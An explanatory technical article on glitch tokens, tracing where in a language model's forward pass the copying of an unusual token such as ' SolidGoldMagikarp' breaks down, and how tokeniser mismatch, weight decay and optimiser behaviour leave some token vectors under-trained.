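# Where in the forward pass a language model fails to repeat an unusual token

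## What does it mean for a model to fail to repeat a token?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a word, a piece of a word, a character or a sequence of bytes, and has its own ID number. Modern models nearly always repeat a short string correctly when asked, but most vocabularies contain some tokens that the model cannot repeat. These are usually called glitch tokens, though strictly the term covers any token that makes a model's output inconsistent with its input. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", an internet username with a space in front of it.

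Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered this failure by accident. In January 2023, as they recount in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they were grouping the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models, by the vectors that represent them inside the model. For each group, they looked up the token nearest the centre. The groups mostly made sense, but the same few odd strings kept turning up at the centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, these were the tokens nearest the centre of the whole vocabulary, but in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, they unexpectedly tended to lie as far from it as possible.

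A web search turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat them. It returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and, consistently over many attempts, "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, produced stranger outputs, including claims that it had not heard, insults to the user, and a different word spelled out letter by letter ("N-E-S-T-A-R-D" for "oreAndOnline"). Rumbelow and Watkins then ran all 50,257 tokens of the shared vocabulary through a repetition prompt and narrowed the failures to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused", such as "bsite", which came back as "website".

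By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT had stopped doing this with the original strings. The usual explanation is that such tokens appeared rarely or never in the training text, so the model had no chance to learn them. That explains which tokens fail, but not where the copying fails between input and output. Asking where requires knowing what the model does between the two.

### From text to token IDs

A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens before the model runs. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a neighbouring pair that often occurs together into a new entry, until the vocabulary is full. The shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary after each merge, even if they hardly ever occur on their own again. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually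 learn these merges from a smaller dataset than the model's training data, and the two may not match.

To encode new text, the tokeniser starts from the smallest units and applies the learned merges in order of priority until no more are possible. The same text therefore always gives the same IDs, although other sequences of IDs would also decode to that text. Giving a model one of those other sequences is called retokenisation.

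In GPT-2's vocabulary, "GoldMagikarp" has ID 42202, and one more merge produces " SolidGoldMagikarp", which has ID 43453. The model then receives only the number 43453, which includes neither the token's letters nor any sign that "Gold" is part of it.

### From token IDs to a prediction

The model has a matrix with one row for every vocabulary entry. The token's ID picks out a row, and this row is the input embedding, the vector that first represents the token in the model. The residual stream starts from this embedding. It is a running vector at each position of the text, and every layer adds its output to it.

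A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each attention head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current vector. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Only attention moves information from one position to another, which makes it important for copying. Normalisation steps in between rescale the vectors to keep them within a workable range.

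After the last layer comes one more normalisation and then the unembedding, a matrix that again has one row per token. Call the row for token *i* its output vector, *u*ᵢ, and call the normalised final state *h*. The token's score, or logit, is their dot product:

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ · *h*

The logit is high when the two vectors point in a similar direction and are long. A few models, including GPT-J, also add a fixed number for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Most of the tests below use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

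Suppose a prompt asks GPT-J to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the answer has reached the point where the string should come next.

1. The tokeniser turns the string into ID 43453 and the rest of the prompt into other IDs.
2. The model looks up row 43453 of its embedding matrix, a list of 4,096 numbers, and puts it in the residual stream at that token's position.
3. Each layer adds the output of its attention and its MLP to the vector at every position.
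4. The model predicts the next token from the last position, not from the position where " SolidGoldMagikarp" stands. Somewhere in the layers, attention has to fetch from that earlier position enough information to tell 43453 apart from some 50,000 other entries.
5. The unembedding scores every token against the final vector at the last position. The copy succeeds if row 43453 of this matrix gives the highest logit.

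Steps 2 and 5 each involve a row numbered 43453. In GPT-J, these rows belong to separate matrices, so its embeddings are untied. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the same row of one matrix represents the token as input and scores it as a possible output. Among the models that Land and Bartolo examined, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral were untied, while Gemma and Command R were tied.

### The repetition test

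To test whether a model can copy a token, researchers put the token's string into a prompt such as "Repeat the string:" and check whether the answer matches exactly. Models not trained to follow instructions need examples instead. Rumbelow and Watkins found that GPT-2 and GPT-J almost never followed a plain request, so they showed each model three strings with their copies, then a fourth string without a copy.

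GPT-J repeated 17 of 85 anomalous tokens in this format, but all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. GPT-2 small repeated 18 of the anomalous tokens, 82 of the words and 89 of the nonsense strings, and GPT-2 XL repeated 43, 98 and 94. Most of the nonsense strings can never have occurred in training, yet the models usually copied them, presumably because the tokeniser breaks them into short pieces that are common elsewhere. The models can therefore repeat unfamiliar strings, but they often fail when an odd string is a single token.

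A repetition test can easily miss the token it is meant to test, because a tokeniser treats a word with a leading space and the same word without one as different entries. *Mind the Gap* (2025) discusses the same problem in multiple-choice exams for models, where the answer letter is one token with the space and another without it, and a widely used evaluation framework handles the space inconsistently across datasets. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, give an example from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model answered a question about the game studio Nitrome sensibly, because the tokeniser split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When one space was deleted, the tokeniser produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model talked about curry.

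Quotation marks can also keep a token from reaching the model. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* put each string in double quotes when it searched DeepSeek's vocabulary. A commenter noticed that "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is one token without the quotes, but that with them the tokeniser joins the opening quotation mark to the underscore and splits the rest into "POST", "SU" and "PERSCRIPT". The model then never receives the token being tested, and the token passes. The commenter wrote that without the quotes, the model identified the string as a "^" symbol every time. Some vocabulary entries can't be produced from any text because of how the tokeniser is set up. Land and Bartolo find these by decoding each ID to text, encoding that text again and checking whether the same ID returns. They exclude the IDs that don't return from their tests.

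Exact-match scoring also has a subtler problem, because it compares strings rather than token IDs. A model that received token 43453 could write " Solid" and then spell the rest in smaller pieces, and it would pass without ever producing token 43453. A pass therefore shows that the forward pass preserved the token's identity, but not that the token's output vector works. Land and Bartolo instead measure the token's probability. They build repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token almost certain to come next, and count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all of them. This method has limitations too. The marker that opens a text in Jamba, a model from AI21, occurs throughout the training data, yet its highest probability in their prompts was about one in a hundred million, probably because the model only receives the marker as input and never has to write it.

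The wording of the request can also affect the result. The DeepSeek search used two differently phrased requests "to avoid missing anything", and a person still had to discard the uninteresting failures: added backslashes, extra or missing spaces, and refusals to repeat slurs. The model repeated some tokens, such as "MentionsView", correctly on some attempts but returned another word or nothing on others. Land and Bartolo mention models that are so biased towards English that they translate a foreign string instead of repeating it, and models that return the same word without its leading space. A strict string comparison would count most of these cases as failures, though none of them has to involve a damaged token.

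### How common the failures are

Tang, Qi and colleagues published the most recent broad count in *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), a paper about repairing such tokens from outside the model. They asked ten open-weight models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it character by character, and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By that standard, between 11.86% and 19.50% of each model's vocabulary consisted of glitch tokens.

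People are likely to quote this figure, but it is the wrong one for the question of copying because it includes failures at counting letters, which is a separate weakness. The length task alone accounts for between 15% and 29% of the tokens on each model's list. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues also give the number of tokens each model failed to repeat, regardless of how it did on the other tasks. These counts are between 6.8% and 9.6% of each model's vocabulary.

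| Model | Vocabulary | Fail repetition | Fail any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.80%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 17,377 (7.00%) | 31,040 (12.50%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 18,444 (7.43%) | 35,261 (14.20%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.84%) | 15,878 (12.38%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.88%) | 20,444 (13.20%) |
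| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.29%) | 36,045 (13.75%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 (8.61%) | 20,426 (15.80%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (8.95%) | 48,287 (18.42%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.15%) | 22,026 (17.17%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.56%) | 6,240 (19.50%) |

The two Llama models share a vocabulary, but the smaller one fails on about 1,700 more tokens, so failure depends on the model as well as the token.

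Even 7% to 10% is far above the rates Land and Bartolo reported in 2024, which were typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. They confirmed 556 tokens for Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues count 11,733 repetition failures, about twenty times as many, in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative with a vocabulary of the same size. The main reason is probably that the two papers define failure differently. Land and Bartolo wanted tokens that the model almost never produces, even under prompts designed to force them out, whereas in *GlitchPatch* a single answer that differs by one byte counts as a failure. Token selection could also explain part of the gap, since Land and Bartolo normally tested only the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious from the model's weights. But when they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of another model, OLMo v1.7, the total rose only from 175 to 191.

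I think the larger count mixes several kinds of failure, only some of which are likely to resemble " SolidGoldMagikarp", but I wouldn't call the count wrong.

 

Some reported glitches do not belong in any of these counts. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, as evidence that the problem persists in current models. According to the post, sending "see the below" followed by a dash to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, makes it write what looks like somebody else's prompt. The reporter first suspected a leak of other users' messages, but later concluded that the model treats the message as an unfinished prompt and continues it. In support, "see the math proof below" produces a proof, and the model, when asked, attributes the text to the user.

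One commenter reproduced the behaviour about 70% of the time after changing the dash, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the API. Nobody in the thread reported a token that the model could not repeat. If the reporter is right, the fault is in how the model distinguishes its own turn from the user's, which doesn't require any token's vector to be damaged.

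### Where a copy can break

The DeepSeek search of January 2025 found failures that look much more like the original ones. It began with the 128,000 entries in DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary and filtered out those with nonstandard characters, which removed most of the Chinese. The model was then asked to repeat each of the remaining 70,698. Willison (2025) singled out " Nameeee", again with a leading space, which the model mistook for emoji or a mathematical expression. Asked who "John Nameeee" was, it answered with John McCain or John the Baptist, among others.

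Other tokens failed less completely. "EDMFunc" gave unrelated symbols and words, but "FullEDMFunc", a separate token, usually came back as something like "FullMoon" or "FullMesh", keeping "Full". "everydaycalculation" turned into the names of other maths tools, such as "percentcalc". "CHANTABILITY" became "MERCHANTABILITY", the longer word it normally appears in.

These examples suggest where the failure might occur, but they don't establish it. It could occur at three points in the forward pass. First, training may have left the token's input vector so uninformative that later layers cannot identify the token, which would fit " Nameeee". Second, the input vector may be distinctive, but attention may not pick it up, or later layers may overwrite the information it carries. Third, the token's identity may reach the last position intact, but its output vector, the token's row in the unembedding,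 may give it a lower score than another token. "CHANTABILITY" might be an example of this, since the model evidently retains something specific about the token but still writes another.

The layers could equally be completing a familiar word before the unembedding is applied, and "percentcalc" could come from an input vector that represents the token poorly or from a precise one that lost detail in the layers. A wrong answer could result from a fault in the embedding, the layers or the unembedding, or in more than one of them. Tied embeddings make these faults even harder to separate. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so a single bad row can spoil the copy at both ends, and changing that row to test one end also changes the other.

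## How does a model copy an ordinary token from prompt to output?

When a model repeats an ordinary word, early layers first add information to the vector at the word's position in the prompt. Attention heads then carry the word's identity to the last position, where late layers turn it into a high logit for that word. Researchers have worked this out mainly on toy models and on open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, so the details are less certain for the largest models.

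### Early layers: from pieces to words

A single-token word has its own row in the input embedding matrix, which should already set it apart from every other word. A word made of several tokens has no such row, so the model has to combine the pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how this happens in Llama 2 7B and three similar models. They retokenised single-token words, splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", for example. At every layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the whole word's row in the input embedding matrix than to any other row.

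In Llama 2 7B, the whole word's row was often the closest from layer 8 onwards, with a peak rate of more than 80% in layer 15. It was the closest in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When the pieces came from a typo instead of a clean split, the rate reached about 40%.

Most multi-token words have no row to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used the model to read the vector. They took the vector at the word's last piece and inserted it into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases. A single vector can therefore hold enough information to reproduce several tokens. However, no layer's vector worked for 22.6% of the words.

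Attention seems to do the first part of this assembly. In 5,571 two-token words, the last piece attended strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. The MLPs then add vectors that resemble the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed only those MLP outputs, found in about 5% of layers, the recovery rate fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

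The model also relies on the assembled word to answer questions. When the researchers split country names in two and asked for the capitals, the model got 88% right. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs.

A word's individual tokens seem to become harder to read from the model's vectors as the whole word forms. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the vectors inside Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each to predict the token at the current position or a nearby one. At the last token of a multi-token name or word, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for the current token and the ones before it. Other tokens did not show this drop. The Llama 2 tests covered 5,063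 prompts about known subjects and 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole, but they call the evidence preliminary. A failed probe only shows that the information is no longer in the form the probe was trained to detect. A score based on the effect also identified fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the Llama 2 texts, so the effect is a weak guide to individual words.

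When a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp" arrives as a single token, the layers have no familiar pieces to combine, so anything they add has to come from that token's input vector and the surrounding text.

### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism in language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace", each name is one token, and the model has just read "Ada" a second time. An induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises the logit of "Lovelace" as the next token.

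The matching depends on an earlier layer, where a previous-token head adds information about "Ada" to the vector at "Lovelace". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the induction head uses this information in its key, the vector it computes at each earlier position for comparison with a query from the current position. The query at the second "Ada" matches the key at "Lovelace" because that key includes information about the token before it.

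The copying part determines what the head takes from the position it has found. If the head gives weight *a*ⱼ to position *j*, whose vector (after normalisation) is *x*ⱼ, it adds this to the residual stream at the current position:

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *W* *x*ⱼ

The head applies the same matrix *W* to every token. Ignoring the final normalisation, position *j* directly changes the logit of token *i* by *a*ⱼ (*u*ᵢ · *W* *x*ⱼ), where *u*ᵢ is again the token's output vector. Matching sets the weights *a*ⱼ. To copy "Lovelace", the head also needs *W* to turn the vector at "Lovelace" into one that points towards the output vector of "Lovelace".

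Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in 2021 in a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that ablation (removing a component's output) confirmed that induction heads contribute causally in such models, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger ones. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracked the heads as they formed in a small model trained on a matching and copying task, which one-layer models failed. Neither kind of head was present at training step 120. By step 200, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token and heads in the next layer had become induction heads.

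A head that attends to the right position might copy the token there, or it might only detect that something has been repeated. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested this for heads that copy names by replacing only the information a head takes from the name's position. The head's output followed the substituted name, which is direct evidence that it copies the name itself.

In larger models, copying is spread across more heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, and these models copied random sequences less well as the distance to the original grew. MLPs may matter too. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a 2026 preprint on eight small open models, removing the MLP from the layer with the strongest induction head damaged copying about as much as removing the head itself, or more. In Pythia-70m, the copying score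 fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. But an MLP block is a much larger part of the model than one head, so this comparison is weak evidence about which of them carries the token.

Frontier models also behave as if they partly copy by matching. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of 1,000 symbols, built by repeating a short block and randomly changing some of the symbols. Accuracy fell as more of the blocks stayed identical. With many identical blocks, the last few symbols the model has copied match several places in the prompt, and it can continue from the wrong one.

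*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Frontier models copied random letters almost perfectly but often wrote too many or too few when the string contained long runs of the same letter. The models lose track of their position in the string. Bad token vectors are unlikely to explain the errors, because the symbols in these tests are very ordinary tokens.

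In a repetition test with a single unusual token, the model has to write the token immediately after a cue, such as a colon or an opening quotation mark, so any matching has to use the cue or the instruction. The unusual token mainly has to supply the content that the head copies.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that, besides induction heads that copy one token at a time, there are heads that copy a whole word or name as a unit. They call these concept induction heads. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

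To find the heads, they used prompts in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice, then changed the first occurrence to leave nothing to copy. They used activation patching, inserting one head's output from the intact prompt into the altered one and measuring how much the probability of the right continuation rose. For token-level heads, they measured the probability of the next random token. For concept-level heads, they ended the sequence with a multi-token name and measured the probability of the name's second token, one position after the patch, because a head that raises this probability presumably carries information about more than the next token.

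The two rankings had little overlap, though some heads served as both concept and token heads. Concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended to the end of a word, where its assembled meaning tends to be. Token heads were more scattered, often in late layers, and attended to the token about to be copied.

The researchers then replaced each top head's output with its average over ordinary text and gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows.

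| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy drops |

The models could still copy English words after either ablation because either route can copy them. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it had copied exactly before, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. The separation between the two routes was less clear in Pythia. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied the same distinction to pronouns and found that removing a small set of concept heads greatly reduced accuracy.

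An unusual token probably depends on the token route, because the model has learned little or no meaning for the concept route to carry. Some glitches, such as DeepSeek-V3's answers to "everydaycalculation", look like copying by meaning alone. The dual-route experiments don't show whether they are, because Feucht and colleagues drew their random tokens from real documents to avoid under-trained ones.

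### Which layers fetch the word

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the repetition test, because the model, Qwen3-8B-Base, has to answer a question with a name from the prompt instead of continuing a repeated sequence. The study used 100 well-known names, half of them single tokens, in five prompts. One prompt states the name on a badge and then asks for that name.

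In the first test, the answer position could read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. Windows in the first half of the model's 36 layers never produced the name. In the second half, success peaked around layer 20, fell around layer 24 and rose again near the end. Blocking attention to the name did little harm in the first half but a lot in two separate groups of layers in the second. The model therefore needed to read the name in these late layers, and reading it there was largely sufficient to produce it.

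Attention from the answer position to the name was still not enough for an exact copy. When He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model often gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, it often got the person wrong or gave no name at all. In those two prompts, the answer position also attended less to the name, and restoring that attention fixed almost all of the answers, though not always to the exact form.

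The surrounding words seem to help the model find the name and preserve its exact form. They generally did not store the name, since nearly every answer was wrong when the answer position could attend only to them.

These results come from one model and only cover famous names, which the model can recognise by meaning as well as by token. The window experiments also counted any correct name for the person as a success, so they show where the model retrieves the person's identity, which may not be exactly where it retrieves the token. An unusual token has no equivalent that would also count as correct, so even a near miss is a failed copy.

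### From the last position to a logit

A small amateur experiment from 2026 examined the last stage in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The author asked the model to "repeat" or "echo" 44 common English words and applied the logit lens, which reads an intermediate state as if it were the final one. The correct word usually first appeared in the lens output at about layer 22 or 23. For "cat", a Chinese phrase meaning "please input here" appeared one layer earlier. The author takes this to mean that the model had identified the task before selecting the word, but the word may already have been present in a form the lens couldn't read.

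Two standard methods for finding the responsible heads in the layer where the word appeared gave different answers. Direct logit attribution computes how much the vector a head adds at the last position contributes to the word's logit through the unembedding alone. Ablation sets the head's output to zero, runs the rest of the model and measures how much the logit changes. For "cat", direct attribution ranked heads 3 and 4 of layer 22 near the top, but the largest contribution was only 0.065. Ablation instead identified heads 0, 2 and 7, with head 2 having the largest effect.

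The two measurements can disagree because ablation includes indirect effects. A head can add a vector that barely changes the word's logit directly but that later layers need in order to produce the word. The author concluded that MLPs do much of the copying. That is plausible, but the two measurements don't establish it, since later attention heads could also use the vector, and setting a head to zero can disturb the model in ways unrelated to copying.

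Head 2 gave about 90% of its attention to the first token in the prompt. Attention only runs backwards, so that token's vector cannot depend on the word to be copied, which comes later, and this 90% cannot carry "cat". The remaining 10% might carry it, but the author thinks the first token is probably an attention sink, a position that absorbs attention a head is not using elsewhere. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found heads that use one throughout language models with more than 100 million parameters, except in the first two layers.

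If the author is right, removing head 2 mostly removes a near-constant vector that later layers depend on. Replacing the head's output with its average would keep the constant part and test whether the rest matters, but the author suggested this test without running it. The experiment also recorded only the correct word's logit, so it cannot show whether another word's logit would have been higher. It tested heads only in the layer where the word became visible, although earlier heads may already have brought the word to the last position.

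### What each step needs from the token

To copy a token, a model first needs a distinctive input vector for it. Its early layers also have to respond to that vector in a useful way.

Next, copying heads have to be able to transport the token's state. An induction head uses the same matrix *W* for every token. Training fits *W* to the tokens the model sees often, so it can fail on a vector unlike the vectors of those tokens, even if that vector is unique. The head also has to attend to the right position, which depends on both the token's key and the surrounding text.

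Finally, the token needs an output vector that gives it the highest logit once its identity has reached the last position.

New tokens can meet these requirements without any change to the model's layers. Kaplan and colleagues added multi-token words to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary as single entries. They built an input row and an output row for each word from its assembled vector, then refined the rows in a short training run with the rest of the model frozen. On Arabic Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted the new entries 40.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% when the rows were averages of the pieces' rows. On English Wikipedia text, the figures were 17.1% and 7.1%. These tests measured prediction, not repetition, but they show that the layers can work with a token that was not in their original training if its input and output rows suit them.

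## How does training leave some tokens with unusable vectors?

Training fits a token's input and output vectors to the text in which the token appears. If the token hardly ever appears, its input vector stays close to its initial value or shrinks, and its output vector shifts to make the model less and less likely to write the token.

### Why a vocabulary contains tokens that the model hardly sees

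Developers build the tokeniser before they train the model, often from different text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's text but missing from the model's text gets a vocabulary entry but no training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) calls this mismatch the underlying mechanism of glitch tokens and credits the explanation to Rumbelow and Watkins.

Models tend to have more under-trained tokens when their training data differs from their tokeniser's, and some of the best evidence comes from models that share a tokeniser. EleutherAI trained the GPT-NeoX tokeniser and the GPT-NeoX and Pythia models on the same dataset, The Pile. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B and 14 in Pythia 6.7B, but 178 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokeniser but learned from other data. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokeniser but also learned from other data,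 and they had 200 and 103 confirmed tokens, compared with 49 in GPT-2 Medium and 67 in GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on the confirmed list for GPT-J but not for GPT-2. The models differ in other ways too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data.

Sometimes a single document is enough to create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, a code model, published the text used to train its tokeniser, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odd tokens. Several came from one document that repeated "Lorem ipsum" text without spaces to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others, such as "Ostschwizertütsch", came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by Swiss German dialect.

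Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, tested this more directly. They trained a tokeniser on about 36,000 code files and counted how many repositories contained each merge. Merges found in very few repositories mostly produced tokens that looked under-trained in the resulting model. Some of these merges were among the first 5,000, including "PHPFHIR", which appeared in only one project. The researchers then changed the algorithm to skip or postpone such merges, and small models trained with the new tokenisers had substantially fewer under-trained tokens. Changing the tokeniser gives stronger evidence of a cause than comparing existing models does, though the models here had only 100 million parameters.

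Even ordinary characters, such as the tab and carriage return, appear untrained in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo suspect that the developers removed them when cleaning the training text.

### Leftovers from merging

A string can also be common while its token is rare. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition" because it was a step towards " practitioner" and " practitioners". The tokeniser uses those longer entries for the ordinary words, so the shorter token appears only in misspellings, broken lines and unusual forms such as "practitioning".

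Merge order causes some of these cases. The tokenizer splits the misspelling " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err" because the merge that makes "err" comes much earlier in the list than the one that makes " practitioner".

The forum post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* looked for such tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The counts below show how many of the 20,610 archive files contain each token. Each file holds many web pages, so the counts understate how much more common the ordinary words are.

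| Token | ID | Files containing it |
|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 17629 | 13 |
| " practitioner" | 32110 | 9,942 |
| "ortunately" | 4690 | 14 |
| "fortunately" | 6668 | 4,329 |
| " volunte" | 7105 | 34 |
| " volunteer" | 13904 | 20,037 |
| " behavi" | 6598 | 65 |
| " behaviour" | 9172 | 20,497 |
| " petertodd" | 37444 | 29 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42090 | 0 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43453 | 0 |

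The IDs are another clue, because they follow the order in which the tokeniser learned its merges. If a fragment nearly always has the same continuation, the two together are almost as common as the fragment alone, so the tokeniser soon merges them. " TheNitrome" has ID 42089, immediately before " TheNitromeFan". "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" also have consecutive IDs. Only the longest of these three tokens occurs in OpenWebText, in one file.

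Watkins separated "headless" fragments, such as "ertain", "acebook" and "ortunately", from what he called true glitch tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd". GPT models had trouble repeating both, but he thought the two problems were different.

Frequency explains only part of the difference. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is missing from OpenWebText, while the fragments appear in at least a few files. But " petertodd" appears in more files than "ortunately" and still belongs to the stranger group. Among the fragments, "ortunately" behaved like a glitch token in the forum post's tests, while " volunte", with 34 files, did not. This would fit a threshold between those two file counts, but two tokens are too few to establish one. OpenWebText is also only a rough guide to GPT-3 and GPT-J, which were trained on other data.

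The kind of text a token appears in may also matter. A fragment's few occurrences are mostly damaged versions of one common word, so the model may learn to treat the fragment as that word. This could be why, in the original repetition tests, the model output "website" when asked to repeat "bsite" but something unrelated when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

### What happens to the input vector

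At each training step, the model predicts the next token at many positions in a batch of text. The loss at a position is −log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the token *t* that came next. The optimiser then moves every parameter a little in the direction opposite to the gradient to lower the loss.

In a model with untied embeddings, a row of the input embedding matrix affects the loss only if its token is in the batch. If a token never occurs in training, the gradient for its row is exactly zero at every step, and the row keeps its random starting values unless something else changes them.

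The usual something else is weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, an unused row *e* after *T* steps is

*e*(*T*) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ *e*(0) ≈ exp(−ηλ*T*) *e*(0)

For a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a decay strength of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3, which leaves about 5% of the original length. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If the average rate is half the starting value, about 22% of the length remains. In both cases the row gets shorter without changing direction, so it stays different from the other unused rows.

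Not every model follows this pattern. According to Land and Bartolo, the code for GPT-NeoX and Pythia applies weight decay only to rows used in the current batch, so unused rows keep their length. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay. OLMo v1.7 applies it to embeddings, and the input vectors of its untrained tokens have lengths near zero.

### What happens to the output vector

The unembedding is different because every prediction uses all of its rows. The softmax includes every token's logit, so a token affects the loss even when it does not appear in the text.

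The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit *z*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ − δᵢₜ, where δᵢₜ is 1 if *i* is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Since *z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ · *h*, the gradient for the output vector is

∂*L*/∂*u*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − δᵢₜ) *h*

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) starts from this formula. The factor in brackets is negative for the correct token, so that token's output vector moves towards the final state *h*. Every other output vector moves away from *h*, in proportion to the probability the model gave its token.

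A token *j* that never occurs is never the correct one. Under plain gradient descent, its vector changes at every prediction by

*u*ⱼ ← *u*ⱼ − η *p*ⱼ *h*

For the same *h*, this lowers the token's logit by η *p*ⱼ |*h*|². Final states vary with the text, but they have an average direction, and the steps along it add up. The steps get smaller as *p*ⱼ falls. If *h* and the other logits stayed fixed, *p*ⱼ would eventually fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so the vector would keep moving, but more and more slowly.

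At every position, training pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens away from the same *h*, and by similar amounts because their probabilities are similarly small. Weight decay removes the random differences the vectors started with, so they end up close together. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns a constant component in its final state that matches this shared direction, which lets it give all such tokens very negative logits at once.

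### Why the optimiser matters

Most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides the parameter's update by the square root of that average. An unused token has tiny gradients, but Adam divides them by a tiny number, so the updates barely shrink as the token becomes less likely.

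Kar (2026) worked out the consequences in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. The simplest case is sign descent, a relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In a model with one adjustable score per token, Kar proved that the score of a token that never occurs falls by the same amount at every step, no matter how improbable the token already is.

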